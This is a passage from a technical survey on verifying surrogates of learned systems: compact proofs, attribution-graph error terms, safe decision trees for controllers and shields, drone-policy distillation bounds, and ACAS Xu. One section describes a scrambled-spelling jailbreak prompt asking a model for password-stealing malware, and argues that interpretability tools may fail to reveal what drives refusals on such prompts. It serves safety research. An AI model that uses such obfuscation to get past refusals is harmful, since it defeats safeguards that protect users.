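Circuit scores rely on sampled inputs and an arbitrary choice of what replaces the missing parts. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids both by using an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the original network. A good explanation shortens the proof by showing which calculations can be skipped. It also allows a tight bound, meaning one close to the true accuracy. The proof must use the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover.

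The experiments used 151 small networks, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. The simple explanation of how they work is that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number with the most weight.

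| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: run all 16,777,216 inputs | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| The paths and the role of number size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them, so they only need to check the simpler inputs. The third proof reduces the computation further by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike and assuming the worst case for them.

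The bounds also measure how faithful an explanation is. Several proofs approximate the attention scores by a single pattern based on the size of the numbers. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for networks whose scores were closer to that pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for comparing explanations obtained by any other method.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each consisting of one main pattern and a small remainder. In the real network, the remainders have little combined effect, but nobody has a short explanation of why. A proof that approximates each matrix separately therefore has to allow for the worst possible combination of remainders. This makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee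 becomes useless. In one proof, using a cruder bound on a single minor path through the network reduced the guaranteed accuracy from 63.3% to 0.0003%.

Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, because there may be no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. For safety, that change would give up the main advantage of a proof, since the dangerous cases may be atypical.

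A guarantee of 95.3% also allows errors on up to about 787,000 inputs, although the networks fail on about 13,000 on average. Overall accuracy has the same weakness as fidelity, but the method works with any measure of performance and can be adapted to other input distributions. In principle, an auditor could use it to bound the miss rate on dangerous inputs alone, if someone can specify those inputs.

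### What an unexplained error term could hide

Rare dangerous behaviour could depend on a replacement model's error terms, because the transcoder is trained to minimise average error, which rare cases hardly affect. If the features captured nothing of the MLP outputs on one token in a million, and those outputs were of ordinary size, the average error would rise by only about 0.0001 percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders have too few features to cover every concept the model may represent, and rare concepts are probably the most likely to be missing.

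Their most direct evidence comes from an attempted attack that asked the model to write malware that searches for passwords, with the spelling and capitalization of the request scrambled. The model refused. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They attribute this to how unusual the prompt was. Attackers often write unusual prompts on purpose, so the explanations may be least complete for the prompts that matter most for safety. This single example shows that error terms can hide the cause of a safety-relevant decision, but because the model behaved safely, it doesn't show that they have hidden the cause of a dangerous one.

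Unlike the mistakes of a distilled tree, the error terms are at least visible in the explanation. A low completeness or replacement score means that the graph explains little about that prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues use the scores partly to identify such cases. However, the scores are available only for prompts that someone has run, so they can't be used to assess a trigger that nobody has tried.

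Small error terms don't guarantee a correct explanation either. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still compute its outputs differently from the model and fail on unfamiliar inputs. Their graphs also leave out inactive features by default. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a question concerns a familiar name. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers need to know what switched the "can't answer" features off. The graph would likewise omit any refusal-causing features that an attack had switched off.

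### Using partial explanations to design tests

An incomplete explanation can still help researchers find failures. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and when they tried one, the complete network wrongly closed a nested list with a single bracket. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment made the sparse network wrongly close a simple list with two brackets.

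These failures are real whether or not the circuit is complete, because the researchers tested the full networks. A wrong explanation used this way only wastes an experiment. Ameisen and colleagues likewise treat their graphs as hypotheses to check on the original model. This approach can find dangers but can't rule them out, because researchers won't think to test for a mechanism that is missing from the explanation.

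Gao and colleagues propose training bridged sparse networks on narrow sets of inputs that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take much less computation than explaining a large model's behaviour on all text. However, the evidence for the resulting circuits would cover only the kinds of deception or refusal that someone had thought to include.

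## Compressing a controller without losing its safety guarantee

A distilled tree learns from a sample of its teacher's decisions, so someone has to check afterwards how it behaves in states outside that sample. This check can be unnecessary when software computes the controller from a model of the system. The software can list the safe actions for every state in a finite table and prove that following the table is safe. If a tree is built from the whole table, that proof can apply to the tree too.

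### Controllers that come with a proof

Suppose a water tank must neither run dry nor overflow. Its level is a whole number, and levels 1 to 4 are safe. In each step, the level rises by one if the pump is on and falls by one if it is off. The software starts with the four safe levels and removes any level from which every action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until no more levels can be removed. In this example, all four levels stay. The software then lists, for each level, every action that is certain to keep the tank within the set.

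| Level | Allowed settings of the pump |
|---|---|
| 1 | On |
| 2 | On, off |
| 3 | On, off |
| 4 | Off |

Any listed action leads to another level in the table, where the same is true again, so the tank stays safe forever.

A controller is permissive if it can list several actions for a state. Having several choices leaves room for a secondary goal, such as saving electricity. A shield can also use a table that lists the allowed actions for each state, and the most permissive shield blocks only the actions it must block to guarantee safety.

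### From a table to a tree

Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, describe a program of the same name that turns such tables into decision trees:

1. If all the states have the same set of allowed actions, make a leaf with that set.
2. Otherwise, try many tests, such as "the level is at most 1", and choose the one that makes the sets on each side most alike.
3. Split the table by that test and start again with each part.

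For the tank, this gives a tree with two tests and three leaves that reproduces the table exactly. To get a smaller tree, dtControl can stop splitting once all the states in a part share at least one allowed action, and keep only the shared actions. The tank then needs only one test, with the pump on at levels 1 and 2 and off at levels 3 and 4.

Ordinary tree learning would not be safe here because it labels each leaf by majority. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a leaf with ten states, in which all ten allow one action, eight allow another and one allows a third. A majority rule would also keep the action that eight states allow, creating misses in the other two. The safe rule keeps only the action that all ten allow.

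Write C(s) for the actions that the table allows in state s and T(s) for those that the tree allows. The construction guarantees that, for every state in the table,

∅ ≠ T(s) ⊆ C(s).

The tree therefore has no misses and always offers an action. Each action it offers leads to another state in the table, so the guarantee applies again at the next step. Unlike a distilled tree, this one can't lead the system into unfamiliar states as long as the model is correct.

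The program also has to choose tests that make early stopping possible. Suppose three states allow the sets {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {x, y}. An ordinary measure treats all three sets as equally different. *dtControl 2.0*, by Ashok and colleagues, uses a measure that favours keeping the first two states together because they share a and b. For a helicopter controller with 280,539 states, the new version produced a tree with 123 nodes, compared with 221 for the old one.

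### Cruise control in eleven nodes

The 418 MB cruise-control table has about 300,000 rows. *dtControl 2.0* compares several smaller versions.

| Representation | Nodes | Keeps every allowed action |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagram that tests single bits | 1,448 | Probably not |
| Tree that compares one quantity with a number | 987 | Yes |
| Tree that stops early | 3 | No |
| Tree that uses formulas from physics | 11 | Yes |

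The results table in *dtControl 2.0* lists the 1,448-node diagram among versions that keep only some of the allowed actions. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) needed 2,115 nodes to represent the full controller as a bit-level diagram in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*.

The formulas in the smallest exact tree come from asking what happens if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. If v is speed, a is acceleration, and the subscripts f and o stand for the front car and our own, the gap d after t seconds is

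d + (v_f − v_o)t + ½(a_f − a_o)t².

The tree first tests whether the gap stays large enough if our car accelerates for one step and then brakes until both cars reach minimum speed. If it does, accelerating is safe, and so are the two gentler actions. Otherwise, the next test does the same calculation for staying in neutral. If that fails too, the car must brake. The other three tests handle the limits on speed.

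Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, can change speed by 2 metres per second each second, and have a minimum speed of zero. A step lasts one second, and the gap must stay above 5 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres. Our car travels 11 metres while accelerating and another 36 while braking, which is 22 metres more than the front car. Accelerating is therefore safe only if the gap is over 27 metres. If our car stays in neutral for the step instead, it travels 10 metres more than the front car, so neutral is safe if the gap is over 15 metres.

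These limits change with the square of each car's speed. A tree that can only compare one quantity with a number needs hundreds of small steps to approximate the curved boundary. The 2020 study tried four ways of choosing tests, some of which used weighted sums of the variables. The trees that kept every allowed action had between 374 and 543 leaves, while the tree with formulas has six. The kinds of tests available therefore mattered far more than the algorithm that selected among them. The algorithm can matter too, since five ways of scoring splits gave trees of 43 to 1,412 nodes for a network protocol. But no scoring rule can select a formula that isn't among the candidates. dtControl 2.0 can fit the constants in a formula, but a person who understands the system has to suggest its form.

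The three-node tree can safely replace the table but explains it poorly, because a reader would wrongly conclude that the original never lets the car accelerate. The 11-node tree has no misses or false alarms, so readers can learn from it both what the original allows and what it forbids.

This difference matters for finding mistakes. The researchers noticed that the controller slowed the car when the car in front was far away, which revealed a bug in the model. The 2020 paper credits this discovery to a tree with "very few nodes", and the 2021 paper credits it to the 11-node tree. If a tree that keeps every allowed action allows only braking at long distances, the original controller must forbid everything else there. In the three-node tree, the same behaviour could mean that dtControl had dropped the other actions.

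### What the dropped actions cost

In *SOS*, Ashok and colleagues measured how much performance a smaller safe tree loses. They pruned a permissive cruise controller by merging neighbouring leaves that shared an allowed action. They then used a learning algorithm to search for the best choices among the remaining actions, and converted the result into a tree.

| Pruning | Nodes | Accumulated distance to the front car (lower is better) |
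|---|---|---|
| None | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| One round | 1,725 | 3,618 |
| Two rounds | 1,267 | 4,240 |
| Two rounds, without splitting groups of fewer than 20 states | 1,131 | 14,039 |

All four trees are safe. The last step removes only 136 nodes but more than triples the distance, so performance can drop suddenly, and the size of the tree doesn't predict the drop.

A smaller tree can reduce the number of sensors a controller needs. The 2020 study includes a building with ten rooms and two heaters, whose controller has 26,244 states. A tree that keeps every allowed action needs 8,648 tests, but early stopping reduces this to three. Each heater then comes on when the temperature in one particular room is 20.625 degrees or lower, so the building needs two temperature sensors instead of ten. The original controller also depends on temperatures in other rooms. Otherwise, the tree that keeps every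 allowed action would be about as small.

### Small shields

Early stopping suits a controller that needs only one action per state, but a shield should leave the agent as many choices as possible. With five actions, a shield can have up to 31 sets of allowed actions, and a tree has to distinguish every set that occurs.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the explanation of a shield into several trees. One tree sorts states into four groups:

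- **Safe:** every action is acceptable.
- **Critical:** only some actions are acceptable.
- **Dangerous:** every action is too risky, but nothing has gone wrong yet.
- **Unsafe:** the system has already violated the specification.

For a critical or dangerous state, a smaller tree shows which actions the shield allows. If someone asks why the shield blocks an action, the software shows what would happen if it were allowed. In one example, a vehicle at position 3 approaches an object at position 7. If it keeps its speed, it reaches position 5, where even braking can't prevent a collision.

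On a simulated three-lane highway, the shield has 232,216 entries and a single exact tree has 555 nodes. The tree for sorting states has 57 nodes, and the trees for actions have about 45 on average. To understand one decision, a reader therefore needs about 100 nodes instead of 555. The complete set may still be larger than the single tree, because the sorting tree has 29 leaves and the total exceeds 555 if a dozen of them need their own action tree. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes and haven't yet tested the trees on readers. The trees also depend on tests that people supply, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle.

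*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compresses shields for systems whose states vary continuously. It divides the range of states into a grid of small cells and computes the allowed actions for each cell. It then merges neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into larger boxes, without changing which actions are allowed in any state.

| System | Grid cells | Boxes |
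|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk with a deadline | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 |

The achievement in the first row is somewhat smaller than it looks, because half of the cells represent a ball that has already stopped, and these are all unsafe. Better coordinates helped much more than merging alone. With the ball described by its energy and speed instead of its height and speed, 1,300 cells were enough, and merging reduced them to 79 boxes. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) likewise found that new coordinates shrank every shield it tested, and that converting the shields to trees shrank them by another one to two orders of magnitude.

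Chakraborty and colleagues instead let branches rejoin, as in a decision diagram, while keeping readable tests such as "the temperature is at most 20". This reduced the number of tests from 8,648 to 344 for the ten-room controller, but only from 493 to 476 for cruise control. Sharing branches helps when the same decision recurs in many parts of a tree, but it doesn't make up for a missing formula.

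### Searching for a good small tree

dtControl starts from a finished controller, which may happen to be complicated even if a simpler one would do almost as well. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, search for the best tree of a given depth instead. In one of their mazes, the best route takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth four. A tree of depth two takes 13.3.

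The program dtPaynt starts with the set of all trees up to the chosen depth. It computes the best controller of any form that is consistent with this set. If that controller is no better than the best tree found so far, the program discards the set. Otherwise, a solver checks whether one of the trees can represent the controller. If none can, the program divides the set in two and searches each part. This often avoids checking trees one by one.

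For a model of a consensus protocol, dtPaynt found a tree with ten tests that achieved 93% of the best possible performance, on a scale where random choices score zero. dtControl's tree had about 38 times as many tests. dtPaynt can also shorten an existing tree by replacing one branch at a time. On a network model with 1.5 million states, this reduced a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of performance. On the larger test models, dtPaynt did at least as well as Vos and Verwer's direct method at every depth. It usually ran out of time before proving that its tree was the best, and it performed poorly on tasks that need deep trees.

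dtPaynt calculates how well its tree performs in the model but, unlike dtControl, doesn't guarantee that the tree chooses only actions a safe controller allows. If performance means the probability of avoiding an accident, a loss of one percentage point could raise the chance of an accident from 0.1% to 1.1%. Some of the small trees also rely on a list of available actions stored outside the tree. When a tree chooses an action that isn't available, the program substitutes a random one from the list.

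### Where the guarantee ends

dtControl needs the complete table, which limits it to systems with a manageable number of states. Nobody can write such a table for a classifier that screens conversations. Even with a table, the tree may be huge. An aircraft controller in the 2020 study has 2,135,056 states and only one action for each, so there are no spare actions to drop. Its ordinary tree has 913,857 nodes.

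The tree also inherits every mistake in the model. Brorholt and colleagues' boxes match their grid exactly, but the program builds the grid from simulations that start at a few points in each cell, so it can miss a rare outcome. The researchers therefore tested the results statistically. A bouncing-ball controller trained under the shield had no failures in 10,000 two-minute runs. This puts its failure rate below 0.053% per run with 99% confidence, which is good evidence of safety but not a proof. A shield can also become unsafe if the user leaves a relevant variable out of the grid.

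States outside the table are another danger. The table omits states from which no action is safe, but a tree outputs an action for every input, and the learning algorithm can assign the omitted states whatever actions keep the tree small. If a sensor fault or an error in the model brings the system into such a state, the tree still outputs an action without indicating that the proof no longer applies.

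Some shields tolerate a small risk. On a simulated icy grid, Rieder and colleagues allow an action if the chance of eventually falling into a hole is at most 7.5%, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the agent repeatedly takes such risks, its overall chance of falling can exceed 7.5%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) found that shields generally need memory to be both safe and permissive, and that those without it are often considerably less permissive. A tree can represent a shield with memory only if it receives that memory as an extra input.

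Even with a correct model, dropping actions can stop a robot from ever reaching its destination, because waiting may be the only action the tree keeps. Ashok and colleagues suggest allowing only actions that make progress towards the target when computing the original controller, so that the robot still gets there whichever of these actions the tree keeps.

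## Proving a property of the surrogate and carrying it over to the original

A neural network trained by trial and error has no table of safe actions, so a tree distilled from it can't inherit a proof from one as dtControl's trees do. If engineers verify the tree but keep the network in control, they also have to show that the result holds for the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, by Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal, attempts this for teams of drones.

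### From a drone team to a model that software can check

In the main experiment, five simulated drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays still or moves up, down, left or right. An episode ends after 200 steps or when the team has captured all the targets. Each drone can sense targets only within two cells but can send one of 128 messages to drones up to eight cells away. The messages build on a scheme from the researchers' earlier paper, *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026). A network computes a list of numbers, finds the closest entry in a learned codebook and transmits only that entry's index.

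Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 decisions from 1,000 episodes and used CART to train a tree for each drone. Trees given only the drone's 14 raw measurements agreed with the network on 78.2% of held-out decisions. The researchers therefore designed 50 features: 15 about space, such as the distance to the nearest target, 20 about communication, and 15 about the task, such as the time remaining. Adding the spatial features raised agreement to 89.4%, adding the communication features raised it to 94.7%, and adding the task features raised it to 97.9%. Because the resulting trees have about 1,800 internal nodes each, too many to read, the researchers suggest that auditors extract the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

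They then translated the trees into the input language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the probability of an event such as a collision from the probabilities of each step. They rewrote every test in a tree as a condition on whole numbers, so that "the distance is at most 3.5 cells", for example, became "the squared distance is at most 12". To allow for the tree's errors, the PRISM model takes the action given by the tree's leaf with a probability equal to that leaf's accuracy on held-out data, and otherwise takes a random different action.

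A model of all five drones together would have too many states, so Farooq and Iqbal calculated the collision probability for each of the ten pairs and added the results. If the ten figures are correct, the total can't underestimate the chance of any collision. For each pair, they represented the other three drones with a statistical model of typical movements, estimated from another 1,000 episodes. Checking the five-drone team took 52 minutes.

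The model met 16 of 18 required properties, including all five safety properties. The two it failed were capturing every target and dividing roles among the drones. The table shows six of the properties, with results from simulating the original networks.

| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
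| Minimum separation always kept | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

Farooq and Iqbal attribute the 1% limit to a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The current edition, *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), contains no such limit. It gives non-binding advice to pilots and mentions drones only to tell pilots to stay vigilant. The limit is also lenient, since it allows one collision in every 100 missions.

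### The transfer bound

Suppose the tree and the network start from the same position in the same environment. They pass through identical states until the first step at which they choose different actions. If they never disagree during an episode, either both have a collision or neither does. The network can therefore have a collision that the tree avoids only in an episode with at least one disagreement. If they disagree on a share ε of steps and an episode has H steps, the expected number of disagreements is at most H·ε. The probability of at least one disagreement can't exceed the expected number, so

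true risk ≤ verified risk + H·ε.

The argument resembles the one behind the T²ε bound for behaviour cloning, but here a mistake can add at most one bad outcome per episode. The argument also works with ε measured on the network's own episodes, because the tree visits the same states until the two first disagree.

For the drones, H is 200 and ε is 0.021, so the added term is 4.2. A probability can't be greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The added term is also the number of times one drone is expected to disagree with its tree in a full-length episode. Farooq and Iqbal state the bound for a single policy, but the team stays on the same path only while all five drones agree with their trees, so the added term for the whole team is 5 × 200 × 0.021 = 21.

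### How much agreement would be enough

To keep a verified risk of 0.3% below a limit of 1%, H·ε must be at most 0.007. With 200 steps, this requires

ε ≤ 0.007 / 200 = 0.000035,

or about one disagreement in 28,600 decisions. The actual rate is 600 times higher. Larger trees help very little. With about 4,200 internal nodes, fidelity rises to 98.3%, which only reduces the added term from 4.2 to 3.4.

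Confirming such a low rate also takes a large sample. If n independent states show no disagreements, ε is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the test needs about 86,000 states with no disagreements. One disagreement would raise that number to about 136,000. Farooq and Iqbal held out 20,000 states. Even if the tree had matched the network on all of them, the bound on the collision probability would have been 3.3%. For a team of five, each of the 86,000 states would have to be a snapshot of the whole team in which all five trees match their networks, so the test would cover about 430,000 individual decisions.

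These numbers depend on the states being independent, but successive states in an episode are very similar. An auditor can instead sample whole episodes and count those with any disagreement. About 430 independent episodes with no disagreement would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.7% of episodes contain one. Foster and colleagues also compare whole episodes in their analysis of behaviour cloning, and their bound on the difference between the surrogate's episodes and the teacher's doesn't grow with episode length. But the drone trees would probably fail the auditor's test in the first episode, since the team averages about 21 disagreements per full-length episode.

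### What the simulations support

Because the bound was useless, Farooq and Iqbal simulated 10,000 episodes with the original networks. The safety figures they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the networks and the tree model. Every difference in their table is larger than the margin printed beside it, although they describe the differences as within the 95% confidence intervals. For separation, the difference is 0.6 points and the margin is 0.29. The tree model therefore differs measurably from the networks, although the networks did better on all six properties.

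A collision rate of 0.2%, or about 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes, is good evidence that the true rate is below 0.4% under the same conditions. This evidence comes entirely from running the networks, so the tree adds nothing to it. A proof about the tree would be more useful if it covered situations that nobody had simulated, but there is no evidence that the tree and the networks behave alike in those situations.

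Starting positions are an example, because the simulations placed drones at random on the grid, whereas a real team might take off together from one corner. The chance that five randomly placed drones all start in a particular 5-by-5 corner is (25/400)⁵, or about one in a million, so there is about a 1% chance that any of the 10,000 episodes started this way. If such launches always ended in a collision, the measured collision rate would almost certainly have been the same. Farooq and Iqbal say their guarantees don't cover clustered starts, starts next to the boundary or positions chosen by an adversary.

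Even the tested distribution is somewhat unclear. If five drones start in random, different cells, two of them will be in neighbouring cells about one time in six. That is hard to reconcile with the drones staying at least two cells apart throughout 97.8% of episodes. Perhaps the simulator spaced out their starting positions, or the separation figure describes a single pair.

Farooq and Iqbal also found that 68% of the disagreements between the trees and networks occurred in crowded regions, where a drone had at least three others within message range, and only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone. They argue that this explains why the safety results transferred so well. But the 7% is hard to interpret without knowing how often drones are that close. If 7% of all states are that close, the tree matches the network as well there as elsewhere. If only 1% are, the tree disagrees with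 the network in nearly 15% of them.

Even if only these close-range disagreements counted, the bound would still fail. A drone would average 200 × 0.021 × 0.07 = 0.29 of them per episode, about 42 times the 0.007 that the 1% limit allows. Ignoring the other 93% of disagreements isn't justified either, because a wrong turn far from any other drone can put the drone on a collision course that the tree would have avoided.

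### A worst-case sum that exceeds the limit

The transfer bound does not account for error in the tree's own risk, which is also an estimate. For seven drones, adding the collision probabilities of all 21 pairs gives 0.41%, close to the 0.38% found in simulation. Farooq and Iqbal allow 0.08 percentage points per pair for sampling errors in their model of the other drones, or 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points in all. They mistakenly conclude that the total is still well below 1%, when adding 1.68 to the original 0.41 gives 2.09%. The same allowance would put even the five-drone team over the limit, at 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%.

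The 0.08 points are how much the collision figure changed when the researchers halved the data for the model, not a true worst case. If that change was in the whole team's figure, applying it to every pair is too pessimistic. But the actual error can also be larger than the change observed in one test. The close match with simulation suggests that the error is small for random starts, but the worst-case calculation adds no support for this.

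### Intervals instead of point estimates

The tree model treats probabilities estimated from samples as exact. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) warns that such estimates "can be off by an arbitrary amount from the true probabilities". An interval model gives each probability a range instead. PRISM can then calculate the highest probability of a bad event across all values in those ranges, as its *Uncertain Models* explains. PRISM added this feature in version 4.8, released in July 2023, but the drone study used version 4.7.

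As a next step, Farooq and Iqbal propose using 99% confidence intervals. They expect these to be 3 to 5 percentage points wide, which would raise the verified collision probability from 0.3% to about 0.8%. Those widths look too optimistic. Their model of the other drones distinguishes 48 contexts by location, number of neighbours and distance, and the median context has 87 samples. With the method they name, an event that never occurred in 87 samples has an interval from 0 to 5.9%, and one that occurred half the time has an interval about 28 points wide. Narrowing the second interval to 5 points would take about 2,700 samples per context.

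All the intervals also have to be correct at once. If each of 44 intervals has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right might be as low as 56%. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) solves this by dividing the permitted chance of error among the states, so the final safety figure is conservative at the stated confidence. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same type of interval to compute a shield that is sound for a system whose probabilities are not known in advance.

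Four of the 48 contexts never occurred in the data. For systems whose behaviour changes only gradually from one state to the next, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a procedure that can include transitions missing from the samples. Including them widens the final result. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, recover some precision when several probabilities depend on the same unknown quantity, because data about one probability also narrow the ranges for the others.

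Better intervals for the neighbours would not account for disagreements between the tree and the network. Each leaf would need an interval too, and 20,000 held-out decisions over 1,801 leaves average about 11 per leaf. A leaf that matched the network all 11 times could still disagree with it up to 24% of the time. The drone model also makes errors at random, whereas a network may make the same dangerous move every time it meets a particular situation. A conservative model has to assume that the errors are the most harmful possible and come at the worst moments.

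### Limiting how far the surrogate can be wrong

Another approach replaces the average rate of disagreement with a limit that holds for every input. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, do this for a small network that stands in for a larger one. They join the two into a single network that outputs the difference between them, then calculate the largest difference, ρ, over a region of inputs. To verify the large network, they run the analysis on the small one and widen its output by a margin at every step. If the widened outputs never lead to an unsafe state, the large network is safe.

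In the paper's example, a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons is replaced by a network with two layers of five. The largest difference between their acceleration commands, ρ, is 1.02. Calculating every position the cars could reach in the three seconds after the front car brakes took 1.1 seconds with the small network instead of 12.4, apparently without counting the one-off calculation of ρ. However, the paper's formula widens the small network's output by a margin of only ρ/2, which is too little. If the small network outputs 0 and the large one outputs 1, then ρ is 1, and a margin of 0.5 doesn't include the large network's output. The method is sound with a margin of ρ, so the example needs to be rechecked with that margin.

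A numerical margin doesn't suit drones that choose among five moves, because the difference between two moves isn't a matter of degree. An engineer could instead try to prove, for each leaf of the tree, that the network always makes the same move as the tree. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) compares tools that can prove that two networks have the same top-ranked output throughout a region, though its technique of tracking the difference between the networks doesn't help with this question. Where the proof fails, the model could allow every move that the network might make at that leaf. If no sequence of allowed moves leads to a collision, the network is safe even where it disagrees with the tree.

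This would be difficult for the drone networks because they have memory. Two situations with the same 50 features can lead to different moves if the network's memory holds different histories, so a proof has to cover every memory state that could occur.

Some conversions preserve the original network's outputs exactly, so a proof about the surrogate also holds for the original. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts certain network controllers into decision trees that compute the same function. This made verification 21 times faster on a task where a car climbs a hill and twice as fast on cart-pole. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) removes neurons without changing the network's output on the inputs under study, leaving about a tenth of them on average.

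When exact methods are too slow, engineers can estimate the margin statistically. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) trains a surrogate on recorded trajectories, calculates which states the surrogate can reach, and enlarges that set by a margin based on the surrogate's errors on separate test trajectories. It measures the error over a whole trajectory, so the result doesn't have to be multiplied by the number of steps. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies a similar method to a network with 60 hidden layers. It uses 200,000 test runs to bound the chance of an output outside the calculated set at one in 10,000.

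These guarantees still depend on where the data came from. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that its basic guarantee applies to the distribution determined by the starting positions and the controller used to collect the data. A margin measured with the drones starting at random positions might not hold when they launch from one corner.

### Verifying the network or using the tree

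Verifying the network itself removes the need for transfer. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) builds an interval model directly from a neural policy, so the model's ranges cover what the network might do. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists several other methods with sound guarantees. According to *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024), most existing techniques can't handle more than one agent. The paper presents a method for several agents that works backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. Farooq and Iqbal consider direct verification intractable for their networks, which also exchange learned messages.

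The remaining option is to let the tree fly the drones, as Bastani and colleagues did with VIPER's verified trees. Then ε no longer matters. In the drone study, this appears to reduce performance only slightly. The tree model captures all targets in 43.8% of episodes instead of 48.2%, and its collision probability is 0.3% instead of 0.2%. The model also includes random errors at the tree's leaves, which the tree itself would not make. Removing them lowers the collision probability to 0.25%.

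Trees would now control the other drones too, and Farooq and Iqbal would still have to replace their statistical model of those drones with one that gives a conservative result. But they could then check a launch from one corner by changing the starting positions and collecting new data on how neighbouring drones behave after it.

If the network's better performance is worth keeping, a verified surrogate can also act as a backup. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extracts a simple program from a network, verifies it and runs the two together, with the program serving as a shield. The program has to behave safely starting from every state in which it might take over, and the system has to switch to it before leaving those states. The program doesn't have to match the network's performance or agree with it on most inputs.

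## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system: a safety mechanism compressed a thousandfold

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. The original version is a table of scores too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers have spent about ten years replacing the table with neural networks and looking for encounters in which the networks fail, so ACAS Xu has a longer record than the drone teams.

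### Seven inputs and five advisories

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family of systems. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu advises turns. Once a second it reads seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory. It then issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

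The designers computed the table by dynamic programming. They divided the possible encounters into a grid, set a large penalty for near collisions and smaller ones for disruptive alerts, and repeatedly updated the score Q(s,a) of each advisory a in each state s:

Q(s,a) ← R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,a′).

Here R is the immediate reward or penalty, T is the probability that state s′ comes next, the maximum is over the next advisory a′, and γ is a discount factor equal to or slightly below one. The system issues the advisory with the highest score. This makes near collisions unlikely but doesn't rule them out, because the score balances their probability against the penalty for alerts.

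The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores change smoothly made it 180 times smaller, which left 120 million states with five scores each, or over 2 GB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen estimated that older certified hardware would need a version below 120 MB. They treated the 2 GB table as the original, although it was already a reduced copy.

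### Trees, networks and the asymmetric loss

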